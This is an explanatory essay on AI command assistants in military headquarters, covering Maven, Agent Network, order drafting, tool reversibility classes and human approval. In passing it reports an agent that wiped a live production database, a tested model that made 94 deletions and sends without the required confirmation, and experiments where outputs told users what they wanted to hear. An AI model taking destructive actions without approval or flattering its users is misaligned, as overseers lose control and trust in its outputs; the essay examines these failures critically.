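# When AI Command Assistants Act: Draft Orders, Sensor Tasking and Messages

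## How a headquarters turns a decision into orders, and what AI assistants do in it

A command assistant is software, built on a language model, that helps a military headquarters plan, write, search, task sensors or communicate. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where use of these tools grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Defence officials usually describe them as advisory, meaning that the software supplies information and options and an officer decides. But the software's output may already be a kind of action, because units, sensors and people respond to it, sometimes before anyone has formally decided anything. Whether it counts as action depends a good deal on how headquarters work, with or without AI.

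### One decision, from mission to order

Every headquarters has a commander and a staff. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes the headquarters of a battlegroup, a force of roughly 600 to 1,200 troops. Ten to fifteen officers and soldiers, most of them working on hardened laptops, each advise on a speciality such as intelligence or logistics. One officer with about twenty years' experience sits in the middle. A US brigade has several thousand soldiers and a bigger staff, but the arrangement is the same.

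The Army manual *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* gives commanders the central role in driving operations, with their staffs in support. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a guide for staff officers that the Army issued in December 2020, describes how the staff does this. It helps the commander understand the situation, make and carry out decisions, control operations and assess progress, and it keeps units outside the headquarters informed. The commander chooses what the unit will do and answers for the outcome, while the staff does most of the reading, calculating and writing before and after that choice.

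A staff turns a mission into an order mainly through the military decision-making process. Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists its seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis (which includes a war game), comparison, approval and orders production. A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out the mission.

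Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river in three days. The brigade commander gives initial guidance, and the staff divides up the time. By Army custom, a headquarters keeps a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to the units below it, so this brigade has about 24 hours to plan. The staff also sends out a warning order, an early notice that a full order is coming. The battalions do not yet know where they will cross, but they can start planning, move engineers closer and check their bridging equipment.

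Mission analysis comes next. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, uses a river crossing to show how a weak staff differs from a strong one. Pitts is a retired colonel who coached units at the Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. In this account, an inexperienced staff copies "conduct river crossing" into a list of tasks and moves on. A better one works out where the river is narrow enough, where the approaches are solid, which banks can support a bridge and where nobody can cross. The field manual FM 5-0 proposes giving mission analysis 30 percent of the planning time, about seven hours for the imagined brigade, and course-of-action development 20 percent. Pitts complains that staffs hurry through mission analysis to get to course-of-action development. When the analysis is done, the commander gives the staff refined guidance.

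The staff then sketches one or more courses of action, each at first on a single page. One might send the whole brigade over a northern site in sequence, while another splits it between two smaller sites further south. In the war game, the staff talks through each option against the enemy's likely responses. The main product is a synchronisation matrix, a table showing which unit does what, in which order, and what event triggers the next move. The staff then compares the options and makes a recommendation, and the commander approves one. People usually mean this approval when they say that the officer decides. The staff turns the approved option into an operation order, which tells each subordinate unit what to do, when and why.

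Much can happen outside that moment. Pitts describes an airborne infantry battalion whose plan sent four companies along the same route to attack a built-up area at night. At the last rehearsal, a company commander asked what order they would march in, and nobody had decided. The senior officers improvised an answer and left. The four company commanders stayed behind, filled the other gaps and divided the objective among themselves, but the battalion's leaders heard none of this. They formally owned a plan that other people had done much to make workable.

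According to *The Operations Process* (2022), a chapter of the Army's field manual FM 3-0, planning normally begins when an order arrives from a higher headquarters and continues through execution. During the operation, the commander and staff revise the plan with fragmentary orders, which are short orders that alter one already in force. If a river rises overnight, a fragmentary order can move the crossing site without changing the rest of the operation order.

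At a division, the level above the brigade, several of these cycles run at once. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on large-scale combat operations, describes one staff cell controlling the current fight, a second finishing orders for the next one, and a third planning beyond that. The division issues fragmentary orders daily and sends warning orders ahead of them so that brigades can plan in parallel and targeting officers can request air, artillery and other effects 72 to 96 hours before they need them. Army doctrine has long paired the planning steps with three warning orders, but Harrell recommends giving the first by voice and merging the other two, because the pace of combat leaves no time for more. A headquarters at war therefore always has several unfinished products in circulation, and people are already working from some of them. Harrell quotes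 a doctrinal description of any plan or order as "an interim product based on information and understanding at a moment".

Most of these products are text, or tables and sketches that text can describe. Staffs write them under time pressure, in standard formats, from long documents that someone has to read first. These are all reasons a headquarters would want a language model for the job.

### Chatbots, tool calls and agents

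The simplest command assistant is a chatbot. An officer types a question, the model returns text, and the officer copies the useful part into a document or discards the text. The Pentagon offers commercial chatbots to its workforce through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the portal had reached 1.5 million users. Officials announced on 31 August that Grok and ChatGPT would join Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

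For an assistant to make tool calls, its developers give the model a list of functions, such as searching the intelligence database, looking up a unit's fuel or sending a message. The list gives each function's name, description and required inputs. When the model produces a correctly formed request for a function, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then produces either another request or an answer. An agent is a language model that repeats this loop several times in pursuit of a goal. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives a scheduled search and an email campaign as typical jobs for an agent.

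In the river example, a plain chatbot asked about crossing sites can draw only on its training and whatever the officer has pasted in. An assistant with tools can query the terrain data, check where the bridging company is and find that the latest drone image of the northern site is two days old. If it has the right function, it can also file a collection requirement, which is a stated need for new information that a sensor is to collect. The queries change little, but the collection requirement adds an item to the list from which somebody assigns drones.

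Whether an AI assistant drafts a message or sends it, the model itself only produces text, and other software determines what happens to that text. The software can save a message to a neighbouring brigade as a draft or pass it to a function that sends it. Developers can add an approval gate, where the software stops until an authorised person accepts or refuses the next step, but they can also leave it out. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs and editor of a publication about agents, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live production database. With a plain chatbot, a person would have had to carry out that deletion by hand.

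### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the best-documented platform in which US headquarters use such tools. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the fullest public description of the platform. It draws on official demonstrations, interviews, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and some unpublished Palantir documentation.

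The platform has spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). NATO allies use it too. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It is also now used beyond the battlefield, including for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

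Maven first puts information in one place. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Before that, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled spending about 3 percent of the time analyzing data and the other 97 percent getting hold of it.

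Its second job is to shorten the process from detecting a target to striking it. CSIS reconstructs the steps from the department's public demonstrations. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, marks a possible target in live video with a yellow box, and analysts remain responsible for checking such labels. Once the user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. Those transfers were slow, but they gave a person the chance to catch mistakes between steps, though it is hard to know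 how often that happened.

US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the opening days of the war in Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Central Command figures in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Harper reported that Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. These figures establish that headquarters used Maven in combat at great scale, but little else. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and munitions a force has, and it doesn't measure how well anyone checked each target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, but cites no test of this.

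The language models' contribution is even harder to isolate. Computer vision finds the objects, while the language models run in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The company's documentation names three tools in that layer. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build and release functions that run on a language model. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official of that agency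 credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody has published the measurements behind those figures.

According to press reports, Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude during operations in the Iran war. Little is known about what officers asked Claude or what they did with its answers. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would come next because of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

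Depictions of an assistant proposing a plan and helping to carry it out come largely from Palantir's own demonstrations. In one from 2023, an analyst asks about conditions on the battlefield, receives several courses of action and moves parts of the chosen plan forward from the same window. The demonstration illustrated capabilities that Palantir planned to build. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes something closer to a working product, in which an agent receives detections from drone sensors and recommends what to do next, but it doesn't document a headquarters at work either.

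Other commands have built their own tools. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts prototyped dozens of applications during the Iran war while working alongside operators at Transportation Command, which moves US forces and supplies around the world.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a set of tools called Agent Network. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a younger firm whose software coordinates AI systems. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds.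 Unlike Maven's chatbot-like tools, which answer an officer's questions, these agents bring matters to the officer unasked.

The same announcement contains the clearest official statement of the advisory position. Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Both assurances were made at the programme's launch. Much of the rest of the announcement, including the promise of rigorous testing and oversight, is in the future tense, and it describes no operation in which a commander used the agents.

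Even taken at face value, the assurance covers only part of what the agents are for. Software that scans everything and presents a few options has to select which reports count as critical developments and which options reach the commander's screen. The announcement includes nothing about who reviews those selections. One Defense Department intelligence security official, who does not work on the programme, was enthusiastic about agents in general but told Defense One that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

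Public material from outside the United States is thin and partly speculative. The article in The Cove imagines an agent called Niner+ that has trained beside one battlegroup commander for years. It reviews the commander's draft intent, war-games courses of action tens of thousands of times and warns of blind spots. Officially it is "no more than an advisor", and the human commander is responsible for every decision. But the author expects the commander to rely on it increasingly, and to listen less to a young intelligence officer who arrived a few weeks earlier. The author argues that if the commander were killed and a successor instinctively deferred to the agent, the agent would in effect be in command. No army has fielded such a system, but the article is plausible as a thought experiment about trust.

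Calling a command assistant advisory is also less reassuring than it sounds, because staff officers are advisers too. In doctrine, they assist and commanders decide. Yet according to the Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, "if staff members do something wrong, the unit reacts and suffers". In the river example, the battalions started moving engineers in response to a warning order, before the commander had picked a crossing site. A command assistant now drafts, searches and files requests as part of this staff work, so its outputs might count as actions even if it only advises.

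## When an assistant's output counts as an action

The term "advisory" officially covers both a paragraph that one officer reads and deletes and a ranked list of crossing sites that a whole brigade staff plans around. Because the term is too loose to separate these cases, the difference between writing an order and giving one is a better place to start when deciding whether an assistant's output counts as an action.

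### What makes an order an order

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often speak to do something, not only to describe the world. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. Austin called saying meaningful words a locutionary act. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as ordering or warning, and a perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as alarming the listener. An illocutionary act can fail even when the words are correct. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a new ship and pronounces a name hasn't named the ship, because he had no standing to name it. John Searle turned such conditions into explicit rules in *Speech Acts* (1969), including the rule that someone giving an order must have authority over the hearer.

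By this standard, a draft operation order is not an order until the commander or an authorised deputy issues it, even if it matches the final version word for word. The draft can still have perlocutionary effects. For example, a battalion planner who reads it may send bridging equipment towards the southern crossing site, even if the order is never issued.

The same text can also be used for different acts. A staff officer who forwards a draft to a battalion "for planning" is not giving an order, but is telling the battalion what to expect, which is also an act and normally a deliberate one. If an assistant saves every draft to a folder that the battalions can read, the battalions learn what to expect without anyone having chosen to tell them.

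Austin and Searle had human speakers in mind, and philosophers have not settled whether a language model can perform a speech act. The answer matters little in a headquarters, because a battalion that receives an order in the brigade's name, in the usual format and over the usual channel, will start to carry it out. The battalion cannot check what the author intended or whether the author was human.

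### Five questions

Speech-act theory explains why armies care so much about signatures. It is less help in deciding how to treat a text that has no authority and moves trucks anyway. These five questions cover both the formal status of an output and its effects:

1. Does anything outside the assistant change without a further human act?
2. Do other people commit resources on the output before anyone approves it?
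3. Does the output make a choice that doctrine assigns to an office-holder?
4. Can anyone undo the effect?
5. Does someone with the time, information and power to refuse stand between the output and its effect?

There is reason to call an assistant's output an action if it changes something outside the assistant, makes an early commitment, or takes over a choice that belongs to an office-holder. A reversible act is still an act, but whether its effect can be undone helps determine how closely to guard it. The possibility of refusal can count either way, because a careful reviewer can keep a proposal as advice, while one who accepts everything has in practice left the decision to the software.

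The question about early commitment should cover only what people commit because they take the output for the start of an instruction. Without that limit, it would cover too much. A weather forecast can also lead a battalion to move its bridging equipment early, but nobody would say that the forecaster moved it. Staff products are different because units routinely start preparing when they receive them, as they do with a warning order.

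### What a tool call changes

For the question about outside change, programmers already have precise categories. Since the 1980s, some programming languages have labelled pieces of code by what they may read or write, so that a compiler can tell which ones are safe to move or remove. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, apply the idea to the tools that language models call. They sort tools into four classes:

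- A pure tool only computes from its inputs, for example turning "next Friday" into a date.
- A read tool looks at stored information and leaves it as it was.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a calendar entry.
- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money.

Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish write tools from destructive ones by their consequences rather than their mechanism. Sending an email makes only a small technical change, adding one item to a mailbox, but they class it as destructive because the recipients have read it. Under their rule, the model must propose any call to a destructive tool and wait for the user to confirm it. The models they tested did not follow this rule reliably without training. One open model with 4 billion parameters made 94 deletions and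 sends without confirmation on a single test set, although its instructions told it to confirm first. A headquarters would use far larger models, so this count doesn't indicate how often those would fail.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) classifies business software tools as read, write or commit, and reports a trial of the design on 85 tools in a commercial system. Commit covers effects that are irreversible or that reach beyond the caller's own area, such as publishing content to every store in a chain. Commit tools must show a preview before they run. Under this scheme, a message from a brigade to its battalions would count as a commit even if the brigade could correct it ten minutes later.

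These labels need some care when applied to a headquarters. "Get the latest image of the northern site" is a read if the image is already on a server. If the software sends a drone to take one, the call moves an aircraft and makes it unavailable for other tasks.

The most detailed list comes from banking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a common way to describe what a bank's agent may do. It divides agents' actions into twelve classes and rates how reversible each one is. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, a senior US bank regulator. The table's last column, which gives rough headquarters counterparts, is not part of their scheme.

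| Class | Example in finance | Their rating | Headquarters counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or retrieve | Query transactions | Not applicable | Look up where the bridging company is |
| Analyse or compute | Run a simulation | Not applicable | Estimate how long a crossing will take |
| Draft for a person | Write a memo or draft filing | Fully reversible | Draft a fragmentary order |
| Recommend or route | Prioritise or escalate a case | Fully reversible | Rank crossing sites, or forward a report to a staff cell |
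| Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible | Add an entry to the operations log |
| Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible | Mark a request for information as answered |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse | Message a neighbouring brigade |
| Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible | Reserve a drone for two hours |
| Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Fire smoke to screen the crossing |
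| File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Submit an official casualty report |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | Open a restricted folder to allied staff |
| Delegate or create agents | Give another agent credentials | Amplifying | Start a second agent that can task sensors |

Most of the ratings carry over well enough, but the ones for drafting and routing don't. In the finance scheme, a draft is for one person. A relationship manager at a bank asks for an email to a client, edits it and sends it, and the client sees nothing until then. In a brigade, the readers of a draft often include planners in other units, who are under pressure to start early. If their units move early, deleting the file won't restore the fuel, sleep or concealment they lost. The scheme treats a sent email as destructive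 because people have read it, and the same reason applies to a draft that a battalion has read.

Misrouting a report loses time in a similar way. Suppose an assistant forwards a report of rising water to the logistics staff, and it takes six hours to reach the engineers. Rerouting the report doesn't recover those six hours. Banks have the same problem when an analyst moves a fraud alert up the queue after the money has gone. The "fully reversible" rating is accurate about the record but can be quite wrong about its effects. A headquarters could reasonably keep the rating for a draft that stays with the officer who asked for it. Hsu and colleagues expect some of this, noting that experts in other fields would need to work out the details.

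### Whose choice it was

An output can also be an action because it settles a matter that was someone else's to decide. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American analysts of command, offered a way to describe this in 2006, when they compared ways of commanding a force along three dimensions: who has the right to make which decisions, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to agents and concludes that introducing one changes all three, often without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should.

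The plainest example from Richard and colleagues is an agent that chooses which sources to query. This seemingly clerical choice carries a decision right because it determines what information the commander has to reason with. A memory that carries over from one watch to the next changes who knows what, because incoming officers inherit context that their predecessors' software accumulated. In one imagined scenario, an agent adjusts priorities and resource assignments across levels of command without waiting for a request. These scenarios are illustrations, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agents in a headquarters.

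A simple way to apply the idea is to ask who would have made the choice without the assistant. US doctrine has the commander decide which information requirements are critical, so software like Agent Network, which picks the developments it shows the commander, at least shares in that choice. The answer is less clear when doctrine doesn't say who decides a detail. The company commanders in Pitts's account divided an objective among themselves because the plan didn't say how to divide it. An assistant drafting from the same plan could fill that gap with a clean paragraph containing an order of march that nobody had chosen.

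Language models also tend to fill gaps. Kovalenko and Redchych included tasks in which a request could refer to more than one contact, so the right response was to ask which one the user meant. None of their trained variants learned to ask. Larger models may do better, but a missing march order is harder to notice than an ambiguous name because a fluent draft looks complete.

### An approver who can refuse

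Much of the official reassurance about these systems depends on a person approving the output. Hsu and colleagues don't treat an approval step as proof that anyone is deciding. They sort deployments into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every material action. In the tier above it, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the logs show that reviewers accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues put the system in the higher tier regardless of its settings. They suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the software intercepts before they take effect, to see how many the reviewers catch.

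The same approach would suit a headquarters, where an approver who appears on the organisation chart as a human in the loop can still fail for several unrelated reasons. A watch officer with forty messages to release in an hour lacks the time to check each one. Another officer may have time but see only a finished paragraph, with no sign that the image behind it is two days old. A third may know that the image is old but lack the standing to hold up a division's order.

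A low rejection rate is ambiguous, though, because a good assistant will produce many drafts that deserve approval. Planted errors are more informative than the acceptance rate because they test whether the reviewer would refuse a bad proposal.

### The case for calling it advice

The opposing view is based on how harm occurs. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) say that autonomous weapons execute targeting decisions, while decision-support systems facilitate them. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake displays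 a false entry on a screen, which leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

The distinction matters because weapons and decision-support systems need different safeguards. Before launching a weapon, commanders can limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and they can keep a way to switch it off. Decision support relies on a user who can challenge, correct or disregard the output. If a military calls both kinds of output "actions", it could add an off switch to a decision-support system when it needed to inform the user better.

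If everything that influences a commander counted as an action, the term would be too broad to be useful. Maps, weather forecasts and an intelligence officer's tone of voice would all qualify, and the term would no longer distinguish the officer who recommends an attack from the one who orders it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the term "AI" in military debates. It covers so many systems that a criticism of one often fails to apply to the next, so they want people to name the particular system they mean.

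An officer who could say that the software had acted might also find it easier to avoid responsibility, which is a legal liability problem in its own right. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed nearly 200 civilians. The cause appears to have been faulty historical data. The commentary says AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike, but it calls the strike a human error and insists that commanders, analysts and technicians must answer for it.

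These are good arguments against counting influence as action, and the five questions are consistent with them, since a forecast that an officer reads, weighs and rejects meets none of the tests. But the SIPRI comparison supports less than people sometimes take from it. Blanchard and Bruun write that the harm is indirect "in principle", and they limit their study to targeting, where the last step is visible and someone is usually responsible for it. There is no comparable last step when a battalion starts to move on a draft order. The unit acts without the approval of the officer who was supposed to decide whether it moved.

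They also concede that the categories blur in practice. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The equipment is the same in both modes, so its category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements. The same is largely true of a language model that can either save a message or send it.

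### Choices that come before the approval

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, goes further and argues that a human decision at the end may explain very little. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, identifies features that make agents that combine sensor data and manage a battle attractive to militaries, and argues that these features also move decisions away from people.

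The agent takes initiative by choosing when it has enough data, when to task another sensor and when to consult a human. It interprets a commander's plain-language requests and works out how to reconcile conflicting reports. It also breaks a goal into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change. Its memory of earlier events affects how it treats new ones, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer.

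For Davidovic, human control requires at least that human judgment be among the first things we would point to when explaining an outcome. Requiring someone's click is not enough. In Davidovic's example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused owned the right type of gun and that someone resembling the accused was nearby, but leaves out a video-supported alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission mostly explains the outcome. Davidovic concludes that when an agent chooses the data, a final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing".

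The example is persuasive about selection but weaker as an argument about machines in particular, because human staffs have always decided what reaches the commander, and no commander could read everything. Davidovic would answer that some person's judgment explains what a human staff selects, while an agent's selection may not be explained by either the developers' intentions or the commander's. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens, which is an empirical question. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have got with agents of this type.

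The conclusion also seems too sweeping. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and a commander with an hour to spare can send a second drone or telephone the engineer who inspected the bridge. Final approval is a formality when the approver has no time or no way to check the output, and the question about refusal tests for this. Davidovic also suggests that an agent must interpret even hard-coded rules about when to consult a human. That is true of an instruction in the model's prompt, but an approval gate in ordinary code blocks the send function however the model interprets its instructions. Davidovic's own recommendations include components that no language model interprets.

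Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a related argument about policy in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for a US think tank. They write that decision support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their imagined case, an assistant combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already on station. The assistant proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates the estimate of harm to civilians, which the officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh.

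The people in this story make real choices, and the lawyer can dispute the civilian-harm estimate. But the ranking determined which targets the analyst looked at, and the estimate came from the same system that proposed the strike. If the estimate is too low, three conscientious people can approve a strike that none of them would have accepted with the right figure. The technical failures described in the memo, such as model outputs that match what users want to hear, were observed in experiments rather than operations, so how often they happen in practice is unknown.

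All this suggests that an assistant's output counts as an action when it removes material and the choice of what to remove belonged to a commander or staff officer, because the software has then done part of that person's job. A recommendation also influences the reader, but it leaves the material in place, so the reader can weigh it and disagree. The reader can't do that with material the software has removed.

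### Where the rules draw the line

US policy mainly distinguishes weapon systems from other systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such software preserves human judgment because it influences the use of force but does not carry it out.

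The directive may be about to change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as its latest revision. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days and review the directive every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described a debate in which nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

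Some of the proposals would count far more of an assistant's output as action. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, even when no weapon is attached. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name an accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. They would also require operators to review each AI-generated target at every stage, and lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

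International talks also focus on lethal autonomous weapons. The current negotiating text under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over these weapons, though states have not agreed on how to define them. Blanchard and Bruun think governments could reasonably add decision support to those talks, start separate talks on it, or create no special process for it.

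Most of these proposals would cover software based on its connection to a target. An assistant that drafts an order to move engineers selects no target, so it would remain outside the rules, even though its draft could send several hundred soldiers to the wrong riverbank.

### One bridge, three outputs

In the example of the brigade that must cross a river, engineers report that the road bridge at the northern site has a cracked pier and can't carry tanks. An assistant with access to the reports could summarise them for the operations officer. It could draft a fragmentary order that moves the crossing south, and save it in a folder that the battalions' planners can open. Or it could send the battalions a message that closes the northern bridge to tanks and directs them to the southern site.

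| Question | Summary | Draft order in the shared folder | Sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything outside the assistant change without a further human act? | No | Yes, the battalions can now see the plan | Yes, the battalions have new instructions |
| Do others commit resources before approval? | No, only one officer has read it | Quite possibly, if planners start moving equipment south | Yes, columns change route |
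| Does it make an office-holder's choice? | Only if it leaves out something important | It proposes one, and makes others if it fills gaps in the plan | Yes, it changes the crossing site |
| Can anyone undo the effect? | Usually, by going back to the reports | The text, but not the fuel or the hours | Only in part, with a correction that arrives after units have moved |
| Does someone able to refuse stand in between? | Yes, the operations officer | Before signature, but not before the planners read it | No |

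On these answers, the summary is advice and the message is an action. The draft is both. It is advice about the order, which still needs a signature, but it is also an action because the battalions start preparing based on it. Moving the unchanged draft to a private folder, where the battalions would not see it, would make it only advice.

The summary is harder to classify than it looks. Suppose one engineer thought that tanks could cross the bridge one at a time at walking pace, and the assistant left that opinion out because four other reports disagreed. The operations officer would then rule out the crossing without knowing that an engineer had thought it usable. Or suppose the staff has connected the summaries to the brigade's shared map. The sentence "northern bridge cannot carry tanks" would then turn the bridge red on every battalion's screen, and tank companies would start looking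 for another route before the operations officer had read the summary.

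## Draft orders and what units do with them before signature

Saving a draft order in a folder that battalions can open is already partly an action, because their planners start work on it. The fullest public account of how a headquarters produces such drafts with AI comes from an April 2026 exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force nicknamed Geronimo. The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division brought its AI tools there, and three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the planning in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

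### From a spoken plan to a signed order

When the division's order arrived, the staff gave it and its supporting documents to an AI tool, which picked out the tasks, restrictions, command relationships and deadlines. Officers checked the result, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. In a June press briefing, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this took less than half an hour (transcript in Wright 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). Either way, the battalions had AI-assisted text to work from long before the brigade had a plan.

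A separate tool then produced a first version of the mission analysis. The operations officer took it into the briefing where the staff presents its findings to the commander. The commander relies on the analysis to know which tasks are essential and what the plan assumes. Someone in the room would probably notice an invented task, but a missing one is harder to spot because nobody discusses a task that isn't on the slide.

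The staff worked out the plan at the map, without AI. About twelve hours in, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers broke in with details. Transcription software turned the talk into text, and a second tool turned the text into a brigade operation order in the Army's format. The first draft was ready half an hour later.

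The captains consider this the most important use they found, because planners think aloud and somebody usually spends hours turning the talk into paragraphs. But the method converts the plan twice, from speech to transcript and from transcript to draft. If the transcription software mishears the name of a phase line, a line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement, the drafting tool can put the wrong name into a well-formed paragraph.

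AI tools also drafted timelines, order paragraphs and the synchronisation matrix. The section chiefs, who run staff sections such as intelligence and logistics, checked these drafts before the commander approved and signed the order.

Every recipient knows from the signature that the text is now an order. In the Army's standard format, the heading gives the issuing headquarters, the place, and the date and time of signature. The order takes effect at that time unless its instructions set another. If the commander doesn't sign the original, a staff officer has to authenticate it. The format also has a line for any change from the commander's earlier spoken orders, so it allows for units that are already acting when the document arrives.

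After signature, each battalion staff turns the brigade's order into its own, and the companies and platoons then do the same with even less time. Army courses give junior leaders four to eight hours to plan, but Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, warns that in the field they may get one or two, with little sleep, to respond to a fragmentary order. They are therefore poorly placed to catch a wrong time in the order, even though they will suffer from it.

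### Why units start early

The U.S. Army wants units to begin work before the order is complete. Its *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (ATP 5-0.2-1, 2020) defines parallel planning as two or more levels of command planning the same operation at nearly the same time, with the higher level sending warning orders to make this possible.

The first warning order goes out at the end of the first planning step, before mission analysis. It gives the type of operation, the general location, what the staff knows about the enemy, an initial timeline and any movement or reconnaissance that should start at once. Commanders may need to order such movements early so that the force is in position when the operation begins. A battalion bases its plans on the whole warning order, although only the immediate instructions are actual orders and the rest is a forecast.

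When time is short, the Army's guide advises staffs to give subordinates all available information as early as possible. It recommends giving a spoken warning order immediately and following it with a written one, rather than waiting an hour to issue a written order. By that standard, a complete AI-assisted warning order within the hour is useful, but it doesn't replace a two-minute radio call.

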